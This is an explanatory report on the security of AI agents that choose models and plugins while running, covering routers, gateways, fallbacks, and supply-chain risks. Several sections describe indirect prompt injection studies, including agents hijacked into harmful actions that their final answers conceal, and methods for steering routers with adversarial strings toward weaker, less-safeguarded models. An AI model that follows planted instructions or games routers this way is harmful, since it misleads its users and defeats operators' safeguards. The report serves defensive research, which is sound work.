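# The model supply chain of AI agents that choose their models and plugins while running

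## What an agent chooses while it runs, and who does the choosing

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools. It might read a file or query a database, then use the result to plan the next step. A developer who builds an agent around one model and a fixed set of tools knows at release everything that will run. But many agents, or the services they call, now choose among several models and sometimes dozens of add-ons during a single task. Runtime selection means choosing the model or add-on for a step while the agent is running, rather than when a developer builds it.

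Agents get their models in two ways. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the agent sends requests to its endpoint, a network address. The customer gets the model's address and name but no copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and run. Most people get these from a model hub, a public download site such as Hugging Face. An agent often reaches hosted models through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers and lets a company reach many of them through one account. A router decides which model handles a request. It can sit inside the agent, at the provider or in a gateway. Many gateways contain a router, so people easily confuse the two.

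Plugins are any add-ons that give an agent abilities or instructions. Some are single tools, such as a function that looks up a supplier. Others are tool servers, separate programs that offer a set of tools to any agent that connects. A skill is a plugin made mainly of written instructions that the agent follows, sometimes with scripts.

In ordinary software, a supply chain is everything that goes into a program that its makers did not write themselves: libraries, the packages those libraries need, the tools that assemble them and the registries they come from. A careful team settles this list before release, in a build file that names each package and version. The file often includes a digest for each package, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and the installer refuses a file that does not match. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast this with an agent booking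 a trip to Berlin in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on running agents. The agent finds a blog post about a hotel discount, then downloads and runs the code library that the post recommends, which nobody had examined when the agent went into service. They call such a supply chain open-ended and impossible to enumerate.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because plenty of ordinary software installs whatever version is newest that day, and the big commercial routers publish the models they pick from. But the timing does differ, and OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, now gives the agentic supply chain its own category.

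### Five choosers

In the simplest case, the developer chooses by writing a full model name or plugin version into the code or settings before the agent runs. Anyone with access to the configuration can see which one was chosen.

A person also sets a fixed rule in the configuration, but its outcome depends on events. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes "opusplan", a setting in its coding agent Claude Code that uses an Opus model for planning and switches to a Sonnet model to carry out the plan. Another common rule is an ordered list of substitutes. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes how the gateway company tries the next model on such a list when the first is down, is over its rate limit or refuses on moderation grounds. The rule shows every possible outcome, but finding out which one occurred requires a log.

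A router chooses a model for each request, usually based on the request's content. The router in Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for building AI applications, is a trained language model with three modes. Microsoft says the default mode considers the models whose quality on the prompt is within a small margin of the best one, for example 1 to 2 percent, and picks the cheapest. Cost mode widens the margin to about 5 to 6 percent, and Quality mode ignores price. Nobody can know the choice in advance, because it depends on an estimate about a prompt that doesn't exist yet. An outsider may write part of that prompt, which gives attackers a way to influence the choice. The developer can see the choice afterwards, since each response includes the name of the selected model, but the agent's user sees it only if the product displays it.

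The agent's own model decides which tool to call or which skill to open. It can also choose other models. In HuggingGPT (2023), an early example from Yongliang Shen and colleagues, ChatGPT read the descriptions of models on Hugging Face, picked one for each part of a task and combined the results. Large plugin collections have made these choices more elaborate. With Tool Search, a preview feature that Microsoft (2026) described in September, an agent searches the collection and adds only the tools relevant to the task, instead of loading every tool definition on every turn. The agent makes these choices while it works, and its transcript records them. Unless the agent has to ask permission first, a human may read about the choices later or never.

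The remote provider can change which model a name refers to without any change to the customer's configuration. In Anthropic's published list for Claude Code, for example, the alias "opus" means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry, and what the aliases refer to changes as new versions come out. A user who wants a specific version can give its full name, such as "claude-opus-5-5", but this has not always kept the version fixed. For users connected directly to Anthropic, an update to Claude Code changed a saved personal setting of "claude-fable-5" to the alias "fable", which referred to Fable 5.1, and showed the words "auto-updated" once at startup. The update did not change settings made by a project or an administrator.

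Microsoft's router has the same property on a larger scale. Microsoft adds new models to version "2025-11-18" without changing its identifier. It listed 28 models under that version at one point, and a later catalogue entry, Microsoft's *model-router*, lists 43 under the same name, including one dated 26 October 2026, eleven months after the date in the version name. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) covered one of the refreshes in between. Customers on default settings lost four models that had reached end of life and gained the GPT-5.6 family without redeploying anything. The refresh also added Claude Opus 4.8, but the router can select a Claude model only if the customer has deployed it separately. Customers who had named their own subset of models did not get the additions. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, pointed out that a stable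 API does not guarantee stable behavior.

Providers also switch models on individual requests for safety reasons. Anthropic runs automated checks on requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, these checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. A document can therefore trigger a switch even when the user typed nothing unusual. A less capable model then reruns the request, and the user gets a notice and a label on the answer.

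Anthropic's own applications fall back to a substitute model by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who call the models directly have to opt in. They can either name the substitutes themselves, which amounts to a fixed rule, or let Anthropic choose. Anthropic does not publish the default routing for each model, but each response includes the name of the model that produced it. Later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour.

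OpenAI's monitors similarly sent traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 when it looked like risky cybersecurity work. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the switch was visible in request logs, but on-screen notices had so far appeared only in a test version of its command-line tool. In all these cases, the customer sees the switch because the provider chose to disclose it.

### What coding agents and their vendors do

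Coding agents are the best evidence of how common this is, because many of them are open source. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the code of 13, each at a fixed version, and records whether they use more than one model. Two of them, mini-swe-agent and Agentless, use one model throughout. OpenHands has code for routing among models but uses a single model by default. Rombaut counts the other ten as routing among models, but the paper's breakdown by strategy omits one of them, DARS-Agent, whose built-in critic runs on the same model that proposes the actions. Nine is the safer count, and one of those nine, Moatless Tools, uses a second model only if configured to.

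Agents use more than one model mainly to save money. Aider uses a cheaper "weak" model to write summaries and commit messages, the short notes that accompany a code change. Prometheus uses a stronger model for analysis and editing and a weaker one for retrieval and test runs, and its developers hard-coded the model for each step. SWE-agent and AutoCodeRover switch models for a different reason. After a failed attempt, they can start again with another model, which may do better. Rombaut found a second model used for safety only in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. That model scores the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and the agent blocks calls that score above 80.

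Most of these choices follow fixed rules. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, comes closest to a full router. It tries seven layers in order until one produces a decision, and one optional layer is a small model running on the user's own machine. In Cline, the agent's own model can switch between a planning mode and an acting mode, each with a separately configured model.

Tools change more readily than models in these agents. Six of the 13 fix their tools at startup, but Codex CLI rebuilds its tool list before every request to the model, and Gemini CLI, Cline and OpenCode can also add new external tools during a session. Rombaut's sample excludes closed products such as Claude Code and Cursor because their source code was not open to inspection, so any account of them has to rely on what the vendors publish.

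In December 2025, GitHub announced that the Auto setting in its coding assistant, Copilot, picked a model based on what was available at that moment (GitHub, 2025). In July 2026, it announced that Auto in the command-line version also bases the choice on how much reasoning a task needs, how complex the code is, how hard the bug is to diagnose and how much tool use to expect (*Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task*, 2026). An administrator's policies limit the pool of models Auto can choose from. Users can see which model answered by hovering over a chat response or looking in the terminal, according to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*. On individual plans, the pool may include what GitHub calls evaluation models, unless the user turns them off.

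OpenRouter chooses a model and then a provider to serve it. Its Auto Router first drops the models that the customer's restrictions exclude. According to OpenRouter, a fast decision model then rates eleven aspects of the request, and a policy weighs the rating against live prices, benchmark results and how much of the conversation a model already has in its cache. The chosen model can change on every turn of a conversation, but the router switches sparingly because a new model has to process the earlier text again at extra cost. OpenRouter then picks which provider's endpoint will serve the model, based on uptime, speed, price and the customer's preferences. The response names the model, but OpenRouter gives the reasons for the choice only to customers who request them.

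The chooser can also change. OpenRouter's *Auto Router*, an earlier description, credited a firm called NotDiamond with making the selections for "openrouter/auto". A newer generation of the router now uses the same name.

### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a company has built an agent to handle invoices from its suppliers. A cheap hosted model plans the work and does the routine steps. For difficult cases, the agent uses a gateway to reach a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. An open-weight model on the company's own server handles bank details, so they never leave the building. An accounting plugin enters bills and schedules payments, and a document-reading skill contains instructions for extracting figures from PDFs.

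An IT contractor sends a bill for €4,180. At each of the following points a name turns into something that runs.

1. The agent calls its cheap model by an alias that the developer put in the settings. The provider maps the alias to its current version of the model, and that version plans the job.
2. The cheap model reads the short descriptions of the installed skills and picks the one for documents. The agent loads whatever instructions and script are in that skill's folder today.
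3. A fixed rule sends the page with the bank details to the local model. The name in the settings leads to a weights file on the server, which an employee downloaded some months ago under another name, the one it had on the model hub.
4. The total is €380 higher than the purchase order. A second rule sends mismatches to the gateway, without the bank details and under the name "auto", and the gateway's router picks a frontier model for this request.
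5. The gateway turns the name of that model into an endpoint at one particular provider.
6. The provider's safety checks read the invoice too. One line bills for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the company's own systems, and a check may mistake the request for help with an attack. If the company has switched on automatic fallback, a different model answers.
7. The answer attributes the €380 to an extra day that the company had agreed to, so the cheap model calls the accounting plugin's tool for recording a bill. The plugin's vendor runs the tool server, and the code that the vendor has deployed that day enters the bill and schedules the payment.

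Companies have three main remedies for the risks at these points. Provenance is checkable evidence of who made a component, what they made it from, and whether anyone has altered it since. Vetting means examining a component before the agent may use it. Pinning means allowing only one exact version of a component to run. The company stores the weights file in step 3 on its own disk, so it can compute a digest, run tests and block replacements without asking anyone. In steps 5 to 7, it has only a name and whatever the provider or vendor is willing to disclose.

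## Why a wider choice gives attackers more ways in

An agent's reachable set is every version of every model and plugin that it could run without a new human approval. This set is usually much larger than what the agent runs on any one day. The invoice agent's settings list a cheap model, a local model, the word "auto", a plugin and a skill. Its reachable set also includes every version the cheap model's alias might later point to, every model in the gateway's pool, the substitutes behind the provider's safety checks, and whatever code the accounting vendor deploys next.

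The set of models an agent can choose from can grow without any action by the company using the agent. The default pool of Microsoft's router grows this way, although Microsoft froze two older versions of the router, one at eight models and the other at four.

The argument that a larger reachable set is more dangerous has four premises: any component could be compromised, runtime selection adds components, nobody reviews each selection, and whatever the agent selects gets the agent's permissions. All four are mostly true, but each has exceptions that a defender can use.

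### Testing the premises

A component can be malicious, meaning someone built or altered it to do harm, or merely weak, meaning it obeys instructions that an outsider planted in a document. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives attackers more to aim at. Chu adds that a defence at one component cannot detect an attack that goes through another. Still, the number of components is a crude measure of the risk, because a weights file on the company's own disk stays the same until someone replaces it, while the vendor of a tool server can change its code every day.

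Runtime selection adds a component, the router, which is only useful if it has something to choose from, so large pools are common. They aren't inevitable, since a router can choose between two models that the company has already tested, and a fixed agent can also have many components, such as 40 plugins. InfoQ pointed out that after Microsoft's August refresh, customers on default settings had candidates in their pool that they had never evaluated. Panagiotidis, the engineer InfoQ quoted, said a new model can differ in which tools it selects, what it refuses and how it fails, among other things.

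The evidence on human review comes mainly from permission prompts, in which an agent asks before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and swapped a clearly dangerous command into one prompt per session. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose and Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, so the gap may be smaller in real work. A router normally chooses a model without showing the user a prompt.

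People are more likely to reject a request when it covers something larger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but 3% of individual permission requests. This is a reason to ask a human when a component enters the set the agent can reach, rather than each time the agent uses it.

According to Yang and colleagues, agents often hold broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that they can finish their tasks. An attacker who influences such an agent can make it use that authority for something the user never asked for. How much of that authority a component gets depends on the design. When an agent follows a skill's instructions, it does so with all its own permissions. The frontier model behind the invoice agent's gateway gets much less, because it doesn't receive the bank details and can't schedule a payment. But its assessment of the extra €380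 still determines whether the company pays.

### The arithmetic

Suppose each of *n* components has the same independent probability *p* of being bad. The chance that all are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is bad is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Take *p* = 1% as an illustration, not a measured rate. The chance of at least one bad component is then about 18% for 20 components and about 35% for 43, the number of models in Microsoft's pool in the later catalogue entry.

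These figures make a wide choice look worse than it is. If each component receives a share *w* of the agent's calls, the expected share of calls that reach a bad component is the sum of all the *w* × *p*. The shares add up to 1, so this sum is just *p*, or 1%, however many components there are. Using twenty components equally instead of one raises the chance that at least one is bad from 1% to 18%, but usually only one is bad, and it handles a twentieth of the calls instead of all of them.

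When harm builds up call by call, as with slightly worse answers, the right measure is the expected share of calls that reach a bad component, and a wider choice does not increase the harm on average. But a single call can be enough to steal a password or pay a false bill, so for these harms the chance of reaching a bad component at least once matters. If one of 20 equally used components is bad, an agent that makes 30 independent choices has about a 79% chance of reaching it.

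Selection matters most when an attacker can steer it, for example through the wording of a document that the router reads. The attacker can then send exactly the calls worth attacking to the bad component, instead of waiting for the agent to choose it. With perfect steering, the risk on those calls rises from 1% to 18%.

The calculation also assumes that every component is equally risky. The expected share falls if an added component is safer than the rest and rises if it is riskier.

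### How far models differ

An attacker who controls none of an agent's components can still hide instructions in a web page, an email or an invoice and hope that the model reading it follows them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, and models differ greatly in how well they resist it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and the correlation between capability and attack success (−0.31) was not statistically significant. The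 participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, so real attackers would usually do worse.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped with the analysis. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for an agent. In a separate evaluation published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on US frontier models.

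Those models are now old. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 attacks carried over from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But resistance to known attacks is a poor guide to resistance against an attacker who keeps trying. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that started from planted instructions, most of them found on real websites, and let an automated attacker rewrite each one up to 63 times in response to the agent's behaviour. The original instructions worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. After rewriting, the success rates rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and 95.41% for Kimi K2. On the original instructions, Kimi K2 had a lower rate than Sonnet 5, at 0.59% against 2.05%.

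How well a model resists an attack also depends on the attacker's aim. Attacks that required the agent to change something, and not just give a wrong answer, succeeded 7.90% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 91.41% against Kimi K2. In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with attacks that sought a nearly correct answer, such as an announcement with the wrong starting time. The models ranked differently depending on whether the attacker wanted an error or something harmful. One of them, Meta-SecAlign-70B, had special training to resist planted instructions. Ordinary attacks against it succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks, while attacks seeking a plausible error succeeded on 36.7%.

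Anthropic commissioned another comparison from a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, which used the software versions available in mid-July 2026. Without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% on average against Anthropic's latest models at the time. The size of that gap needs independent confirmation because Anthropic paid for the work and the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model.

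Attackers gain more from steering an agent's choice of model when the models differ this much. In the competition, attacks on an agent that split its work evenly between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have succeeded 4.5% of the time on average. An attacker who could choose the model would have succeeded 8.5% of the time. A weak model in the pool therefore adds risk even if the router rarely uses it, because an attacker may be able to steer work to it.

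Routing to save money can also assign the steps exposed to attack to a model that is easier to hijack. In the invoice agent, the cheap model does the routine steps, which include reading whatever a supplier sends. The cheapest Claude model in the competition, Haiku 4.5, was also the easiest in its family to hijack, with a rate of 1.3%. Under Chen and colleagues' rewritten attacks, it was hijacked on 78.81% of tasks.

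### Shared weaknesses

The 18% figure assumes that components fail independently, but many share a gateway, a code library, a base model or much of the same training data. These shared dependencies make it less likely than the formula suggests that any component is bad, but more likely that many are bad at once. In the extreme case, all 20 components are bad whenever one is. The chance that at least one is bad then drops from 18% to 1%, but switching to another component doesn't help.

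Chen and colleagues' results allow a rough check on whether models fail independently. If their seven agents had done so at the measured rates, attacks would have succeeded against all seven on about 12% of the tasks. They succeeded against all seven on 27.73%, or 284 tasks. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent, on 314 tasks, and on about nine in ten of those they also succeeded against every other agent. The attacker had tuned its text to each agent separately, which suggests that some tasks are easy to attack whichever model does them.

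A single attack can also work on several models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their benchmark that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and ran them on the other models, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read a document therefore has the best chance with an attack designed for the strongest one.

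Ordinary mistakes show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The study measured forecasting errors rather than security failures, and some of the answers may have been in the training data. But the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause of the correlation, and that could plausibly produce shared security weaknesses too.

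### Combinations

Components that are safe alone may not be safe together. An agent with 5 models and 40 plugins has 45 components but 200 pairs of one model and one plugin. A new version of one plugin means testing five of those pairs again, and a sixth model adds 40 more. If the agent uses two plugins in the same task, there are 780 possible pairs of plugins and, with 5 models, 3,900 combinations of a model and two plugins, which is more than most companies could afford to test.

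*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) analysed 1,520 skills, of which 651 passed inspection on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and an automatic rule flagged 47,075 of them, or 22%, because their combined abilities matched a forbidden pattern. A typical worry is a pair in which one skill reads files and the other sends data over the network. The rule is designed to miss few dangerous pairs, so many of those it flagged may be harmless in use.

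*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested such combinations. In one experiment, one skill found targets and another could act on them. The first skill alone led to harm in none of the runs, and the second alone did so in 1.4% on average. With both, the rate exceeded 90% on DeepSeek-V4 and was lower on Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. If a company approved the two skills after testing them on one of the more resistant models, it would know little about what happens when its router picks DeepSeek-V4.

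### When one model continues another's work

Models in the same task also affect one another. When an agent switches models midway, the new model normally receives the transcript so far: the instructions, the earlier model's reasoning, its tool calls and everything the tools returned. It also inherits any files the earlier model changed.

In *The Handoff Tax*, an August 2026 study from Amazon's cloud division, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues measured how switching models partway through a task affects the quality and cost of the work. They used 500 programming tasks from real GitHub issues and paired a weaker, cheaper model with a stronger one, Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched in both directions, at seven points in the work, and varied what the second model received, but always kept the files the first model had changed. They did 58,000 runs in total,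 including those in which one model worked alone.

The table shows how much of the quality gap between the weaker and the stronger model each kind of handoff recovered. Zero means no better than the weaker model alone, and 100% means as good as the stronger one alone.

| What the second model received | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
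|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| Changed files only | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A strong model that took over with the full transcript recovered less than half of the gap. For the Claude pair, it solved 69.2% of the tasks at $1.61 each. Discarding the weaker model's work and restarting with Opus would have solved 79.2% at $0.90 each, including the cost of the discarded work. Removing the transcript helped the strong models but hurt the weak ones, which had benefited from a stronger model's notes.

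Ganz and colleagues ran each task once per configuration, with only two pairs of models and no attackers, so applying their results to security requires an inference, though a fairly direct one. If honest mistakes in a transcript can hold back a stronger model, a planted instruction or false conclusion there may influence it too. Sending a suspicious task to a better model is therefore a weak remedy unless the agent also discards the earlier transcript and files. Some newer systems pass a model's internal states to the next model instead of text. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that this can seriously weaken the receiving model's safety training and its defences against planted instructions.

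### The case for several suppliers

A company's agent that relies on one supplier stops working when that supplier has an outage or has to withdraw a model, and a security breach at the supplier exposes everything the agent does. If two suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently, an agent that uses only one is without service for about 88 hours a year, while an agent that can switch between them is without service for under an hour. This is why Microsoft's router redirects requests to another model by default when one fails.

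Variety among models can also hinder attackers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that attacks optimised with access to the internal workings of open models did not transfer to frontier models. This may not last as open models improve.

Whether an extra model adds risk depends largely on how the agent uses it. Each model adds another way in if any one of them can cause a payment, but if two must agree before the payment goes out, an attacker has to beat both. If each model has a 1% chance of being bad, independently of the other, the chance that both are bad is 0.01%. Codex CLI adds a second model for this kind of protection, to score the risk of each tool call.

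But checkers also tend to miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check missed 116 dangerous commands. Human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands overall. At that rate they would have stopped about 16 of the 116, but they stopped only 6. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model to do what its training forbids. One guard model let through 3% of one family of attacks and 19% of another, so a second layer that adds a lot of protection against one attacker may add little against another.

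The benefits of more suppliers also shrink quickly. In the outage example, a third supplier can prevent at most the remaining hour of downtime a year, and extra suppliers don't help if they all sit behind one gateway that fails. At *p* = 1%, each further component that can act alone adds almost one percentage point to the chance that something in the set is bad. This tradeoff favors two or three suppliers over a pool of 43 models. Microsoft's router allows the narrower choice. If a customer names a subset of at least two models, the router also looks for replacements only within that subset.

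## How attackers steer the choice

A router chooses a model by reading a request, and an agent's model chooses a plugin by reading the plugin's own description. Outsiders write much of this text. When the invoice agent sends a disputed bill to the gateway under the model name "auto", the contractor who wrote the bill wrote part of what the router reads. These choices affect security because they determine which model's weaknesses matter and whose code runs. But most developers built their selection systems to save money or find a useful tool, and gave little thought to who writes the text those systems rely on.

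### How a router scores a request

A typical learned router gives each request a single score that estimates how much the request needs the expensive model. Requests that score at or above a threshold go to the expensive model, and the rest go to the cheap one. To set the threshold, a developer scores a sample of ordinary requests and picks the value that sends the desired share of them to the expensive model.

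In one common design, the score is the estimated probability that the stronger model would give the better answer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, set the thresholds of four routers so that half of a set of school maths problems would go to the stronger model. One of the routers compares each request with earlier ones for which people had judged the models' answers, and its threshold came out at 0.2287. A request that scores 0.220 would therefore go to the cheap model, but if an attacker adds a short string that raises the score by 0.016, to 0.236, it goes to the stronger model. The attack on this router raised scores by 0.016 on average, which moved 89.6% of the requests that had been below the threshold because the scores were so close together.

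*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) derives the rule that such scores approximate. A router should pay for the stronger model when

(quality of strong − quality of cheap) / (cost of strong − cost of cheap)

reaches a cutoff, which depends on the overall quality the developer wants. Nothing in this formula measures how easily an attacker could hijack either model, or how much damage would follow.

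Other systems use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and a check either accepts the answer or passes the request to a stronger model. An attacker can then target the check. The same paper gives an example similar to the invoice agent. A small model extracts a date, an account number and a total, and the check confirms only that all three are present and in the right format. A wrong account number in the right format passes, and the invoice never reaches the stronger model.

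### Pushing a request over the threshold

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "control-plane integrity". The control plane is the part of a system that decides which models to call, and it has integrity if nobody can subvert those decisions through the wording of a request. A system can lack control-plane integrity even if every model in it works as intended.

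One attack puts a short, meaningless-looking string in front of a request. An automated search finds the string by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score the router gives the request. The same string works on almost any request. Finding one took half an hour or less on a machine with a single graphics processor. Telling the router to treat a request as complex did not work well.

Shafran and colleagues attacked four open-source routers: the similarity-based one described above, a matrix-factorisation model, a small text classifier and a language model trained to rate difficulty. They calibrated each router to send about half of all requests to the stronger model. Zhang and colleagues later used the same four routers.

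In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the router's design and parameters. The attacker's strings moved between 73% and 100% of the requests that would otherwise have gone to the weaker model to the stronger one, depending on the router and the test questions. No request moved from the stronger model to the weaker one. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the target router and develops the string on a different one. The results varied much more in this setting, and on one set of multiple-choice questions, between 16% and 82% of the requests moved to the stronger model.

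They also tried 40 of these strings on commercial services in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions. At Unify, 79% to 91% of the requests bound for the cheap model went to the expensive one instead, which multiplied the total cost by about 1.7. At NotDiamond, the figure was only 15% to 21%, though the service already sent 82% of unaltered requests to the expensive model. At OpenRouter, nine of the 40 strings moved every request from a Llama model to GPT-4o, which raised the cost to more than eight times the original, and the other 31 had no effect.

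Defenders can try to filter out gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For the similarity-based router, a perplexity filter caught 97% of altered requests while flagging 3% of normal ones. Shafran and colleagues then made their search favour more predictable strings, and the same filter caught none of the altered requests. With these strings, the attack's success rate against that router on the multiple-choice questions fell from 90% to 59%.

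Having a capable model inspect or paraphrase every request would probably work better, but it would use up the savings that justify a router. A service could also watch for customers whose requests reach the expensive model unusually often, but an attacker can open new accounts.

### Higher cost, lower quality, weaker safeguards

A customer who tricks a router into using the best model gets a better answer than they paid for, or runs up someone else's bill. An agent's owner usually has more to fear from attackers who push the router towards the weaker model. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with three goals: raising cost, lowering the quality of answers, and sending a harmful request to a model with weaker safeguards. They used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one.

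The table shows how many requests the attack redirected, out of those that would otherwise have gone to the other model. The first figure in each cell is for an attacker who could see the router's scores, and the second is for one who could not.

| Router | Higher cost | Lower quality | Weaker safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 98.6% / 90.4% | 74.2% / 38.8% | 23.4% / 13.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% / 62.8% | 94.8% / 77.4% | 92.4% / 62.6% |
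| Similarity-based | 89.6% / 79.4% | 71.4% / 17.8% | 44.8% / 10.2% |
| Language model | 85.8% / 41.0% | 10.4% / 29.8% | 8.7% / 35.8% |

The second figures probably overstate what an attacker could achieve. They come from readable text that GPT-4o wrote after analyzing typical requests, and the researchers had used the routers under attack to pick those requests.

It is harder to push a request to a weaker model than to a stronger one, partly because strange text makes a request look more complex. But attackers could steer the matrix-factorisation router in both directions. The attack on quality cut its score on the maths problems from 38 to 15.1, and the attack on safeguards raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 42.8% to 73.4%.

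The 42.8% rate was already high, though it involved no attack on the router. GPT-4o alone gave harmful answers to 10.4% of these requests and Mixtral alone to 76%, so splitting the traffic evenly between them produced roughly four times GPT-4o's rate. Zhang and colleagues chose the even split, but routers can also send harmful requests to weaker models without being set up to do so. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that most prompts in a standard set of harmful requests went to the weaker of two models, and that attacks succeeded more often as a result. A survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), describes a benchmark in which routers that sort requests by category sent jailbreak attempts to weaker, less safe models and kept the strongest model for simple questions. Harmful requests are often short and plainly worded, so a router that assesses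 only difficulty can send them to the less protected model.

Zhang and colleagues' defence is a detector that checks requests before they reach the router. They trained it on pairs of requests, some with attack strings and some without, to tell whether two requests are of the same kind. It compares each new request with four known normal ones and blocks the request if most of the comparisons come out as different, which takes about 0.009 seconds. In tests, the detector caught nearly all the attacks, including the readable ones that a perplexity filter missed. Letting the four routers vote made almost no difference, because the same strings fooled all of them.

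The detector had already trained on other strings made by the same three methods. The test of how well it prevents rerouting used simple requests pushed towards the expensive model, which is the least dangerous of the three goals. An attacker who knew the detector's internals and tuned the string against it still succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The detector also wrongly flagged about 4% of honest but complex requests. If one complex request in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 40 false alarms for each real attack.

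Nobody appears to have published a retest of the commercial routers that companies use now. Zhang and colleagues' experiments cover open-source routers from 2024, and OpenRouter has replaced its router since Shafran and colleagues tested it. Newer studies tend to measure the effect of accidental changes to requests instead. *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) describes a router that looks for fixed text patterns. Its accuracy fell only from 76.43% to 75.62% when the wording or formatting of requests changed. This suggests that typing errors have little effect on the router, but not that it would resist an attacker who searches for a single change that works.

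### Giving the router less to decide

A company could stop attackers from steering the router with text by showing it only facts that the company's own application supplies. The invoice agent could report that a bill exceeds its purchase order, and leave out the bill itself. This loses some information about difficulty, so the router will waste money on some easy cases. The facts also have to be hard to manipulate. If the agent reported the size of the mismatch, the contractor could still influence the choice by changing the total. The chosen model also still has to read the invoice, including any instructions hidden in it.

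A stricter option is to fix the model by task type. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* describes this as a common practice for medical, legal, financial and security questions, where a hard rule selects a stronger model however simple the question looks. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) measures a router's stability as the share of reworded requests that still go to the same model. A fixed assignment scores 1, and a random choice among *N* models scores 1/*N* on average. But the assignment is only stable if the attacker can't change the task type. A model that reads the invoice and labels it "routine" is itself a router, so the invoice's text could still steer the choice. It is safer to base the rule on what the step can do, so that any step that can lead to a payment gets the designated model.

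Companies that want to keep a learned router can limit the kinds of mistakes it can make. The survey on routing points out that sending an easy request to a strong model wastes money, while sending a hard one to a weak model risks a wrong answer. A company could therefore set a minimum level of protection for each task and let the router choose only among models that meet it.

The closest test of this idea involves security rules rather than models. In *ROPE* (2026), a language model acts as a router that adjusts the rules on where an agent may get the values it puts into a tool call. Over 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Gemini-3-Flash each tightened 16 rules, but Opus loosened two and Gemini loosened 67. When the router could only tighten rules, no attack succeeded with any of the four routers tested, although these attacks did not adapt to the defence.

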